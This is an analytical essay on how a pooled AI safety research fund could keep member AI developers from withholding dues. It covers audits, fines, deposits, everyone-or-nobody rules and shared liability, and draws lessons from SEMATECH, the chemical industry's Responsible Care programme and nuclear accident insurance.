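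An AI pool can pay for audits out of ordinary dues, so that no member can fund the research without also funding enforcement. Twelve random audits would cost $12 million, or 0.2% of what sixty members owe. An auditor paid by the pool would also depend less on any one company than an auditor hired by the company it audits. Its budget would still depend on the members as a group, and it might go easy on one that supplied 40% of the money.

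### Fines too small to deter

Suppose the members can agree only on a mild penalty, say a fine equal to the sum withheld, and the pool catches half of all 5% shortfalls. A member of the larger pool that withholds $5 million gains about $4.8 million and pays an average of $2.5 million in fines, for a net gain of about $2.3 million. Its managers may also come to see the fine as a fee for being allowed to withhold.

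For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge parents a small fine for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled within a few weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had regarded the teachers' extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, but the fine led them to treat it as a service they could buy.

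Penalties could similarly weaken compliance in a pool that currently relies on embarrassment. If a company's finance department sees the 5% as a moral obligation, it might come to feel that an expected charge of $2.5 million discharges that obligation. The comparison is limited, though, because the teachers' fine was tiny and nobody consulted the parents about it.

Small fines may work considerably better when the people subject to them have consented. Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, compared public goods games with no fine, a fine too small to make free-riding unprofitable, and one large enough. The small fine did little when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose substantially when group members voted for it. Tyran and Feld argue that a vote in favour leads people to expect others to comply, which is enough to make conditional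 cooperators comply too. However, groups that voted for a fine may have contained more cooperative people to begin with, so part of the rise might have happened anyway.

It is encouraging that AI developers would choose their own rules, but they could vote for a mild fine because each expects to pay it now and then. One safeguard would be a fine that starts low for a first shortfall and rises steeply for repeats. An honest company with a 1% chance each year of a mistaken finding would have only a 0.01% chance of being penalized two years in a row, while a company that withheld 5% every year and faced a 50% chance of detection would have a 25% chance.

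### Embedded evaluators as auditors

An auditor working inside a company could see far more than one reading its annual report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would work like the supervisors embedded in banks, verifying that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. A contribution to a pool is also a commitment, so in principle the evaluators could check it.

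Anthropic has so far gone further than OpenAI. It started with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The ban on customer data could be a problem for a pool that wanted to value chips at what customers paid.

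METR has already handled some of the records that an auditor would need. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, and let it interview staff, for a separate assessment of how fast the company was improving its models. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, so access to a company's records doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. But counting the hours that a company delivered is much simpler than estimating what has made its research faster.

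An audit's findings may be harder to publish than to obtain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. In a pool, those other developers are the members waiting for the audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about compute as commercially sensitive. If each member owed 1% of its computing power and the pool published the number of chip-hours each had delivered, rivals could multiply a member's figure by 100 to work out its total computing power. The auditor could avoid this by reporting only the percentage of its dues that each member had delivered, but the other members would then have to trust the auditor because they couldn't check the figure.

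OpenAI's arrangements are a poorer fit. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own agreed scope. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's team will stay for four months and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, whereas a pool collects dues every year. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the material OpenAI offers, but doesn't mention records of which team received which chips.

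The assessors also have limited contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

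Those restrictions matter because the researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team knew they were short of chips. An evaluator who could speak to them privately and compare their requests with the scheduling records would probably have noticed the shortage within months. If the evaluator could meet only approved staff, those staff might have said that allocation was under review.

Developers also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that companies have given it the model access and free usage it needs for its work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at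 least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each, which is what each of five equal contributors would owe to a $1 billion pool, so money for pooled auditing evidently exists.

Evaluators may be hard to find. Putting six in each of sixty companies would take 360 people, many with skills that the companies also want to hire. A large pool would have to keep permanent teams at its biggest members, where a 5% shortfall is worth the most, and rotate a few other evaluators among the rest at random.

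## Can the terms of joining remove the gain from defecting?

A pool could collect fines more easily if it already held deposits from its members. Developers could require these deposits as a condition of joining. They could also make defecting less attractive in other ways, such as by agreeing that nobody owes anything until everyone has joined.

### Deposits

*Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a deposit scheme for groups with no authority over them, such as countries negotiating a climate treaty. Each member first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral body. If anyone declines, the body returns all the deposits and the scheme ends. If everyone pays, the members then decide whether to contribute, and only those that contribute in full get their deposits back.

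A member that pays nothing gains *c*(1 − *m*) and loses its deposit *D*, so if the pool always notices, defaulting doesn't pay when

$$D > c(1-m).$$

The deposit therefore has to exceed $55 million in the six-member pool and $95.5 million in the sixty-member pool. With 600 members sharing the same benefits, it would have to exceed $99.55 million, which is almost the whole contribution.

At that point a deposit serves little purpose for members that owe cash. A company willing to hand over $95.5 million as security for $100 million could pay the $100 million instead. Deposits make more sense for computing power, which members can deliver only over time, and for promises that run for several years.

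A member of the larger pool would also need $195.5 million available to contribute $100 million. Gerber and Wichardt acknowledged in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, that ambitious targets can fail for this reason, and they suggested working in instalments. If dues were $25 million a quarter, the deposit would only have to exceed about $24 million, and the member could reuse it the next quarter. But a company could then forfeit $24 million in the first quarter, refuse to make another deposit and escape the remaining $75 million of its dues. To prevent this, the pool would have to stop whenever a member failed to renew its deposit, and the other members would be reluctant to stop it.

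Under Gerber and Wichardt's rules, a member loses its whole deposit for any shortfall, however small, so deposits work well against small defections even when audits are poor. In the sixty-member pool, a company that withholds 5% gains about $4.8 million and risks $95.5 million, so a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The same is true in the six-member pool, where both the gain and the deposit are smaller.

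The same rule could cost an honest company $95.5 million if its data centre failed. If the pool wrongly took the deposits of 1% of honest members each year, each honest member would lose an average of nearly $1 million a year, and the chance of detecting a real 5% shortfall would have to exceed 6%. Taking only 5% of the deposit for a 5% shortfall would be fairer, but with a $95.5 million deposit it would work only if the pool caught every case.

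Deposits also make it natural for the member to prove that it contributed, rather than for the pool to prove that it didn't. Gerber and Wichardt saw this as an advantage, and it would be a considerable one for chip-hours, since the member has the records. But a pool that accepted those records unchecked would again rely on each member's own report.

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested deposits in the laboratory. Groups came close to the best possible outcome when an agreement required everyone to join, but deposits were far less effective and sometimes disruptive when only some people had to join.

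The coalition of 23 companies out of 60 illustrates one possible reason. If a company could earn 10% on its money and the neutral body earns only 4%, a $95.5 million deposit costs the company $5.7 million a year. That is small compared with the $170 million that each member of a full pool nets. But each of the 23 nets only $3.5 million, so the deposit would cost it more than it gains from the pool.

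Paying for enforcement can cause similar problems. McEvoy (2008) found that groups produced less of a public good when coalition members could break their commitments and also had to pay for enforcement, partly because a stable coalition then needed more members. If enforcement cost each of the 23 companies $4 million, for example, they would need a 24th to come out ahead. Groups produced significantly more when everyone had to join.

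A deposit may help even if it is too small to make defaulting unprofitable. In Cherry and McEvoy (2017), *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, such deposits helped people coordinate, even when the benefits of the public good were uncertain. Developers could therefore start with modest deposits, though a company that is short of chips has much more to gain by defaulting than a participant in a laboratory experiment.

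In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could reassure rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One speculative option was a deposit on a much larger scale, in which a third party would hold American assets in escrow and keep them if the United States broke its word.

It is unclear when the third party should return the assets, since a government could behave well until it got them back and then defect. This is less of a problem for a pool with annual dues, because a company that took back its deposit and didn't make another would reveal its intentions.

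The size of the deposit is harder to settle. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that looks large today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. In the six-member pool, the deposit has to rise from $55 million to $93 million if a member owes chips and can use them to get ahead. If getting ahead became worth as much as the chips, the deposit would have to exceed $155 million, which is more than the member owes. A pool would need to raise its deposits as chips became scarcer, which is when members would least want to pay more.

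Patell and Guest also worry that a powerful state could take its assets back by force. A company is more likely to ask a court to freeze the deposit while it disputes the shortfall.

Their most practical idea for a pool is a deposit that its owner can still use. The United States could keep AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. A developer could similarly run some of its work on chips that an independent host would switch off if the developer defaulted. This would cost less than leaving money idle, but the chips would lose value. If $95.5 million worth of chips lost a quarter of their value in a year, the developer would have to add about $24 million worth to keep the deposit large enough.

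### Who keeps a forfeited deposit

If the other members kept a forfeited deposit, they would profit from finding that a member had fallen short. A $55 million deposit would give each of the other five members $11 million, so a company accused of a shortfall would have good reason to suspect its accusers.

A pool that can measure only its total contributions needs an outsider to keep any forfeited deposits. Suppose each of the six members deposits $60 million, and all of them forfeit their deposits if the total falls short. If the pool then splits the $360 million equally among the members, each gets its $60 million back. If an outsider keeps the money, a member that defaults gains $55 million but loses $60 million, so it does better to pay.

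This is an application of Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border's (2004) notes on that article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explain the problem as how to pay team members who can observe their total output but not one another's effort. Holmstrom concluded that free-riding in such teams creates a role for an outside party, which can run an incentive scheme whose payments to the team don't add up to what the team produced.

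Holmstrom's result is less helpful in a pool where members sometimes fall short by accident. If each of sixty members has a 2% chance of doing so each year, all sixty would lose their deposits in about 70% of years. Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the result holds for members who care only about average gains and losses, but not generally for those who dislike risk.

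Rasmusen's alternative is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. The team keeps all the money, so no outsider has to collect the penalties. The contract can work in more situations than any other that keeps the money within the team, but six rival companies seem unlikely to accept a rule that could fine all but one of them.

An outsider that keeps the penalties would profit when the pool failed, so it shouldn't also measure contributions. A charity with no say over the audits would be a safer recipient than an auditor paid a share of the penalties.

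### Everyone joins or nobody pays

Deposits can protect a contribution only after companies have agreed to make it. To help get them to agree in the first place, the terms can include a minimum participation rule, under which nobody owes anything until a set number have joined.

Refunds make such a rule much safer for the companies that commit first. In the earlier example of a $600 million testing centre worth $270 million to each of six members, paying made sense only if a member saw at least a 37% chance that the other five would all pay. If the pool returns the money whenever it falls short, a member loses nothing by paying, even if it doubts the others will.

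Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, showed that refunds can work well when people may offer any amount they like. In their main example, a group builds a streetlight if the offers cover its cost. If the streetlight is worth more to the group than it costs, the group builds it in every equilibrium that passes their tests for sensible behaviour.

The tests are necessary because the game also has bad equilibria. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and two people each value it at 0.6. If both offer nothing, neither can do better by changing their offer alone, since paying the full cost would be a loss. But neither would sensibly offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that an offer below 0.4 won't get the streetlight built, while a larger one might. That rules out both offering nothing.

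The outcome can still be very unequal. In the testing-centre example, the pool could reach its target with four members offering $150 million each and two free-riders offering nothing. None of the four would want to reduce its offer, because the centre would then fail and that member would lose $120 million of net benefit. Fixed dues would prevent this if the members could agree on them.

Bagnoli and Lipman assumed that everyone knows what the streetlight is worth to everyone else. In *Voluntary Contribution Games*, Bagnoli and McKee (1991) gave laboratory participants that information and found that the scheme worked about as well as predicted. AI companies would know less about one another than those participants did.

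In its simplest form, the scheme also fails when the group can build a smaller version of the project. Bagnoli and Lipman give the example of two people who could build one streetlight at a cost of 1, or two at a total cost of 2.3. Each person values the first streetlight at 1 and the second at 0.7, so both are worth having. To raise 2.3, at least one person has to pay 1 or more. If that person pays 1 less, the group still has 1.3, which is enough for the first streetlight, so the person saves 1 and loses only 0.7.

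Their solution was to collect for one streetlight at a time and stop as soon as a round fell short. A safety pool could likewise divide its research into packages, each with its own target and refund. It would have to be prepared to cancel a $600 million package that fell $30 million short, even though all its members would probably rather have a $570 million package than none.

Alexander Tabarrok was more concerned that people might not sign up at all. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) starts with the assurance contract, which commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If signing takes even a little effort, and each person expects the others not to bother, nobody signs. Tabarrok proposes that a sponsor pay those who signed if the contract fails.

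Suppose a foundation promises each of the six developers $1 million if it signs and any of the others refuses. By signing, a developer gains $170 million if all the others sign and $1 million if any refuses, so signing is better in both cases. The foundation pays nothing if all six sign. The most it could pay is $5 million, if exactly one refuses. With sixty developers, the maximum would be $59 million.

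That argument assumes the sponsor knows roughly what the good is worth to each developer. Tabarrok also considered people who keep their valuations private. When their valuations were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and production cost nothing, the sponsor's most profitable contract succeeded only half the time. When 100 people had valuations clustered around the average, the best contract required all 100 to sign and succeeded more than 99% of the time. A sponsor would therefore do better with developers of similar size than with a mixture of large companies and start-ups.

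Tabarrok also assumes the contract is enforceable. A company could sign and then fail to deliver, so a five-year pledge of computing power would need a deposit as well.

People may reject an agreement that leaves somebody out, even when it would make them better off. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, put people in groups of four for 20 rounds and gave each person 20 points per round. Those willing to commit to contributing all their points could form an organisation, but only if all of them voted for it. Anyone who stayed outside could keep their points and still benefit. The table shows how often the volunteers approved an organisation.

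| Number of volunteers | Per-member return of 0.4 | Per-member return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

At a return of 0.4, three volunteers who formed the organisation would each have ended a round with about 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. They still voted it down more than three-quarters of the time. The person who stayed out could have ended with 44 points by contributing nothing.

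Groups formed an organisation 43% of the time at the lower return and 61% at the higher one. Most of these organisations included all four people, contrary to the prediction that self-interested people would form only the smallest profitable one. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfairness, which made the organisations that formed larger but also led people to reject many that would have been profitable.

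This resentment could make an everyone-or-nobody rule more believable. If five of six developers have signed and the last one refuses, the five could drop the rule and net $125 million each, while the sixth would get $225 million without contributing. The holdout may expect them to do that. In the experiment, people often preferred to have no organisation, but a company's board would find it harder to tell investors that it had given up $125 million because a rival was getting a better deal.

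Requiring unanimity also gives every company a veto, which it could use to bargain for lower dues or to block the pool. A threshold based on computing power would be less rigid. With the shares in the earlier example (40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4%), the pool could start once companies holding more than 90% of the computing power had joined. The four largest would all have to join, but either of the two smallest could stay out if the other joined.

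### Why large groups may never agree

Unanimity becomes much harder to reach as a group grows. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's consent when each party alone knows what a yes is worth to it. They proved under mild conditions that if these values are independent, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile proposal approaches zero as the number of parties grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the group as a whole would gain.

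Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of valuing the testing centre at only $50 million and therefore refusing to pay $100 million. The chance that all of them are willing to pay is 74% with six developers but only 5% with sixty.

The pool could offer a discount to companies that value the centre less. But it can't tell which ones those are, so every company has a reason to ask for the discount. In a small group, a company that understates the centre's value to it runs a real risk of causing the project to fail. In a large group, one company's claim hardly affects the outcome, so each can safely understate the value, and the project fails because too many do.

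The theorem probably makes the prospects for AI developers look worse than they are. Only a handful of companies lead the field, and they know a good deal about one another's businesses. Their valuations are also unlikely to be independent, since a scandal that hurt one company would probably hurt the rest. A pool of sixty that included many start-ups would be closer to the case Mailath and Postlewaite described.

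### Shutting out defaulters

A group needs unanimity less if it can deny the benefits to people who don't pay. Tabarrok gives the example of a bridge that only people who signed the contract may cross. Anyone who values the bridge at more than its price should sign, however many signatures the contract requires.

If the pool could withhold all its benefits from a defaulter, the defaulter would save $100 million but lose $270 million, leaving it $170 million worse off. This would be true in a pool of either size, because the defaulter would lose everything it got from the pool instead of only its share of what the missing money would have produced. Underpaying by 5% would be unprofitable in the sixty-member pool if the chance of detection was above about 2%.

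Some benefits reach a company whether it pays or not, such as a lower risk of an accident that damages the whole industry. Suppose a fraction *x* of the benefits goes only to paying members. A defaulter in the sixty-member pool would still get (1 − *x*) × $265.5 million, compared with the $170 million it would net by paying. Excluding defaulters from that fraction therefore deters a complete default if *x* is more than 36%. In the six-member pool, *x* has to be more than 24%.

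Keeping research secret might be difficult. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that once a company releases tools for making AI behave as intended, others may be able to copy or reverse-engineer them. A pool with sixty members would also have sixty sets of employees who could leak the research.

A pool that succeeds in keeping its findings secret creates a worse problem, because the company it shuts out may be the one that most needs them. The threat to withhold urgent findings also isn't very credible, since few responsible companies would keep quiet about a serious danger to punish a rival for not paying its dues.

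Withholding computing power would do less harm. The pool could publish all its findings but let only members in good standing run their own safety work on its cluster. A company that defaulted would lose something valuable, and the public would still get the research. But the hours that members book would be unavailable to outside researchers. To make up 36% of the benefits in this way, the pool might have to spend a large part of its budget on services for its own members.

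### Sharing the bill for a catastrophe

Friedman's main proposal is to make companies pay for more of the damage that safety research could prevent. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, much as American nuclear plant operators help pay for a serious accident at any one plant. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and modelled it on the funds that American states use to pay the customers of failed insurers.

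Sharing liability could greatly increase the per-member return. In the earlier five-company example, each dollar of research averted $5 of expected damage, of which each company would have borne ten cents and the public $4.50. If liability law made the companies bear the public's losses in equal shares, each would bear another 90 cents. A dollar of research would then save each company a dollar, so a company that owed cash would gain nothing by defecting. With fifty companies, each would bear only ten cents of the $5, and a company would again gain by defecting.

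Friedman would charge riskier companies a larger share of the bill. The formula might use each company's computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI. A company with 40% of the total risk would bear $2 of the $5 and would fund the research even if nobody else did. A company with 4% would bear 20 cents and would still prefer to let others pay.

A company's chips and revenue mostly reflect its size. A careful developer and a careless one with the same amount of both would owe the same share, so the formula would do little to reward care unless it also included something like audit results.

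The proposal would also shift less of the damage than the example assumes. In its simplest version, the others pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. This discourages companies from taking risks at one another's expense. But Friedman acknowledges that bankrupting a developer could be harmful if it was close to a safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous company bought its assets. One alternative is for the others to cover damages above a fixed sum through loans that the responsible company must repay.

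The scheme also depends on courts finding companies liable. If courts rarely do, the other companies have little reason to fund prevention.

Even the whole industry might be unable to pay for the worst cases. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. If the responsible company could pay $25 billion of a $125 billion loss, five others would owe an average of $20 billion each. The largest technology companies could probably pay that much, but they could not cover the cost of a pandemic.

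A $20 billion exposure would give each of the five a strong reason to watch its rivals and press them to be careful, which is one of the main benefits Friedman expects. With 59 others, the same bill would average $1.7 billion each, and each company would have less reason to watch the rest itself. A company facing either bill would also gain far more by refusing to pay than by withholding $100 million in dues, so a deposit designed for those dues would be much too small.

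### Charging for something companies want

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a matchmaker that would fund safety research by charging companies a fee for each deal it arranges, instead of annual dues. Developers could benefit from sharing chips, data or technical discoveries, but such deals are difficult to arrange between rivals. The matchmaker would find suitable partners, settle the terms and check that both sides kept to them.

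The fee is a Pigouvian tax, a charge for the harm an activity does to others. Here, cooperation does harm by making both companies' AI advance faster, which leaves less time to make it safe. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the resulting increase in expected damage.

The companies will use the matchmaker only if its fee is less than their gain from the deal and less than the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Once two companies have met, though, they might make their next deal in private. The matchmaker would discourage this by refusing to arrange further deals for any company it caught doing so.

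Suppose each deal is worth $100 million to each company before they split a $20 million fee, and each company makes one deal a year. Going around the matchmaker would save a company at most $10 million. Exclusion would cost it $90 million a year, or $810 million in total if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. To deter private deals, the matchmaker would need to detect only slightly more than 1% of them. Exclusion would deny the company business opportunities but not safety findings.

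Kapelko's argument assumes there are few companies, so that secret deals are easy to notice and each company expects to need the others again. It also assumes that the gains from cooperation comfortably exceed the fee. But in Kapelko's formulas, a more productive deal raises the fee and the gain in the same proportion. So if a catastrophe would be costly enough compared with what the companies are worth, the fee will exceed the gain from every deal. Then no companies would cooperate through the matchmaker, and it would have nothing to spend on research.

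The most demanding assumption is that the research the fees pay for doesn't also make AI more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of it does, collecting more money can't make safety catch up in time. In a stricter version of the model, if even a little of the research speeds up AI, raising the number of deals far enough is counterproductive. The matchmaker would therefore fund only projects whose measured overlap with capability research is low, but Kapelko admits that for some kinds of work there is no agreed way to tell safety research from capability research.

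Independent testing is a less contentious service to charge for. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund, to which leading companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. A non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that they didn't depend on the companies they tested.

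Koivula and Tlaie don't propose a penalty for companies that fail to pay. The fund could refuse to assess their models, which would matter to companies that need independent assessments under the European Union's code of practice for AI. But that could expose the public to an untested model. The fund could instead test the model, report any danger to regulators, and withhold the assessment from the company until it paid.

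Linking dues to capital spending lets the fund grow with the industry, but companies would have to decide how much of that spending was for general-purpose AI. A company that attributed $10 billion of data centres to its other businesses would reduce its dues by $5 million.

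## How have industry pools outside AI fared?

Companies in other industries have tried several of these terms. American chipmakers paid research dues based on their sales, chemical companies adopted a safety code as a condition of belonging to their trade association, and nuclear operators have to share the cost of a serious accident. The chipmakers' arrangement comes closest to a safety pool, because competitors paid every year for research that all of them could use.

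### Chipmakers' dues

In 1987, American chipmakers that were losing ground to Japanese rivals formed a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing. It began with 14 members, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, and spent roughly $200 million a year, of which the Department of Defense paid almost half. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between six months and two and a half years.

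These limits meant that small companies owed a larger share of their sales. A company with sales of $50 million owed 2%, while one with sales of $5 billion owed 0.3%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. But the limits also meant that the smallest and largest members could not lower their dues by slightly understating their sales. A member with sales of $1 billion could have saved $500,000 by hiding 5% of them, though Irwin and Klenow don't report that anyone did.

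Government matching makes defection less attractive, especially in small pools. In the earlier six-member pool, a member got back 45 cents for each dollar it paid in. If a government matched every dollar, the member would get back 90 cents, and its gain from withholding $100 million would fall from $55 million to $10 million. With 14 members sharing the same benefits, the gain would fall from $81 million to $61 million, and with 60 members, only from $95.5 million to $91 million.

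At first, SEMATECH kept some of the benefits for its members. Equipment makers that developed a product with its help couldn't sell it to outsiders for a year, and only members could license SEMATECH's discoveries for the first two years. Outsiders and equipment makers objected strongly. The consortium suspended the one-year ban in late 1991, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. It also gave up the licensing rule.

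Members defected openly, by leaving. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had stopped concentrating on manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. Annual spending on projects with equipment makers had grown in two years from under $30 million to about $130 million, more than half the budget. Although the companies did not cite it, the end of the one-year ban may also have made leaving easier, since outsiders could now buy the same equipment with less delay.

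A member had to give two years' notice before leaving, which would be a useful rule for an AI pool. In the treaty models described earlier, a company that leaves stops paying at once. Two years' notice would give the other members time to find another contributor or cut the budget.

Irwin and Klenow examined whether SEMATECH had led its members to do more research by comparing six members with 65 other firms between 1970 and 1993. If the members had used the consortium to commit themselves to research that helped the whole industry, their total research spending should have risen by at most the roughly $100 million a year they paid in. If they had used it to avoid duplicating each other's research, their spending should have fallen.

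Total research spending by members of Sematech, the US chip consortium, fell by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year. That total includes their dues, so their in-house research must have fallen even more. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and past members about the effect on their spending, and five replied. Three said their dues had come out of an unchanged research budget, and two said the consortium had allowed them to spend less.

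This may have been a success for the chipmakers, because they could learn the same things for less money. An AI developer that covered its dues by cutting its own safety research would be doing much the same, which might be harmless if several developers had been running similar tests.

The $300 million figure is doubtful. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the analysis on the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One published fall of 1.04 percentage points came out as 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms in the original data weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. After adding 46 firms and five more years of data, they still thought that members had probably reduced their research spending somewhat, but the margins of error were too wide to say by how much.

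Members of SEMATECH, the semiconductor consortium, probably valued it, since they kept paying for it. After federal funding ended in 1996, the companies contributed more than before. A few years later, SEMATECH's successor had 13 corporate members, five of them foreign. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better manufacturing, while paying about $17 million a year. An AI safety pool may have no comparable benefit to offer its members, since most of the damage it prevents would have fallen on the public.

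### A chemical code without penalties

In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that called for better conduct from members rather than money. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the programme.

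The codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. The industry's trade association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", said it would expel persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone.

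King and Lenox studied toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than other companies. A company with a bad record has more to gain from looking respectable, so the worst AI developers might be keen to join a pool with few requirements.

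After the programme started, members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. The evidence that they were slower is weaker, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more fully.

The whole industry's toxic emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half during the study, so a member could truthfully announce a large reduction while falling behind its competitors. The American Chemistry Council, as the association now calls itself, says its members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. One can't tell how much of that cut the programme achieved without knowing what other companies did over the same period.

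The association responded to criticism by replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member also needed third-party certification. King later took a more favourable view in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He wrote that the association had also designed a way to discipline companies that didn't comply, and that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste.

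Studies that followed the industry until 2010 were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with others in a sample of 821 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants and found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

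One possible explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a company has the right procedures even if those procedures achieve very little. The companies that signed the White House Accord could have the same problem with the auditors they have agreed to hire.

### Nuclear operators and one another's accidents

American nuclear operators share the cost of serious accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators owe an equal share of the excess for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). These payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after the accident.

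The country's 95 covered reactors could raise about $15 billion in this way. If that wasn't enough, the operators could owe a surcharge of up to 5%, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The full surcharge would raise another $750 million. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide more.

An accident that did $5 billion of damage would cost the operators about $47 million per reactor. The most careful operator would pay as much per reactor as the one that caused the accident, so the formula doesn't reward care. Whether operators would pay promptly is also largely untested. The United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to a story quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

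Congress added the retrospective premiums in 1975, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that nuclear operators did not set up an effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island. Friedman's proposal to make AI developers cover one another's unpaid damages has the same weakness, because they would owe nothing until after a catastrophe.

Three Mile Island changed the operators' behaviour because it hurt all of them. The public and regulators turned against the whole industry, which became less profitable and built fewer plants. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those with nothing wrong with them. Accidents abroad also strengthened successful anti-nuclear movements in countries such as Germany and Switzerland. An operator that had done nothing wrong could therefore lose much more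 than its $158 million share of the damages.

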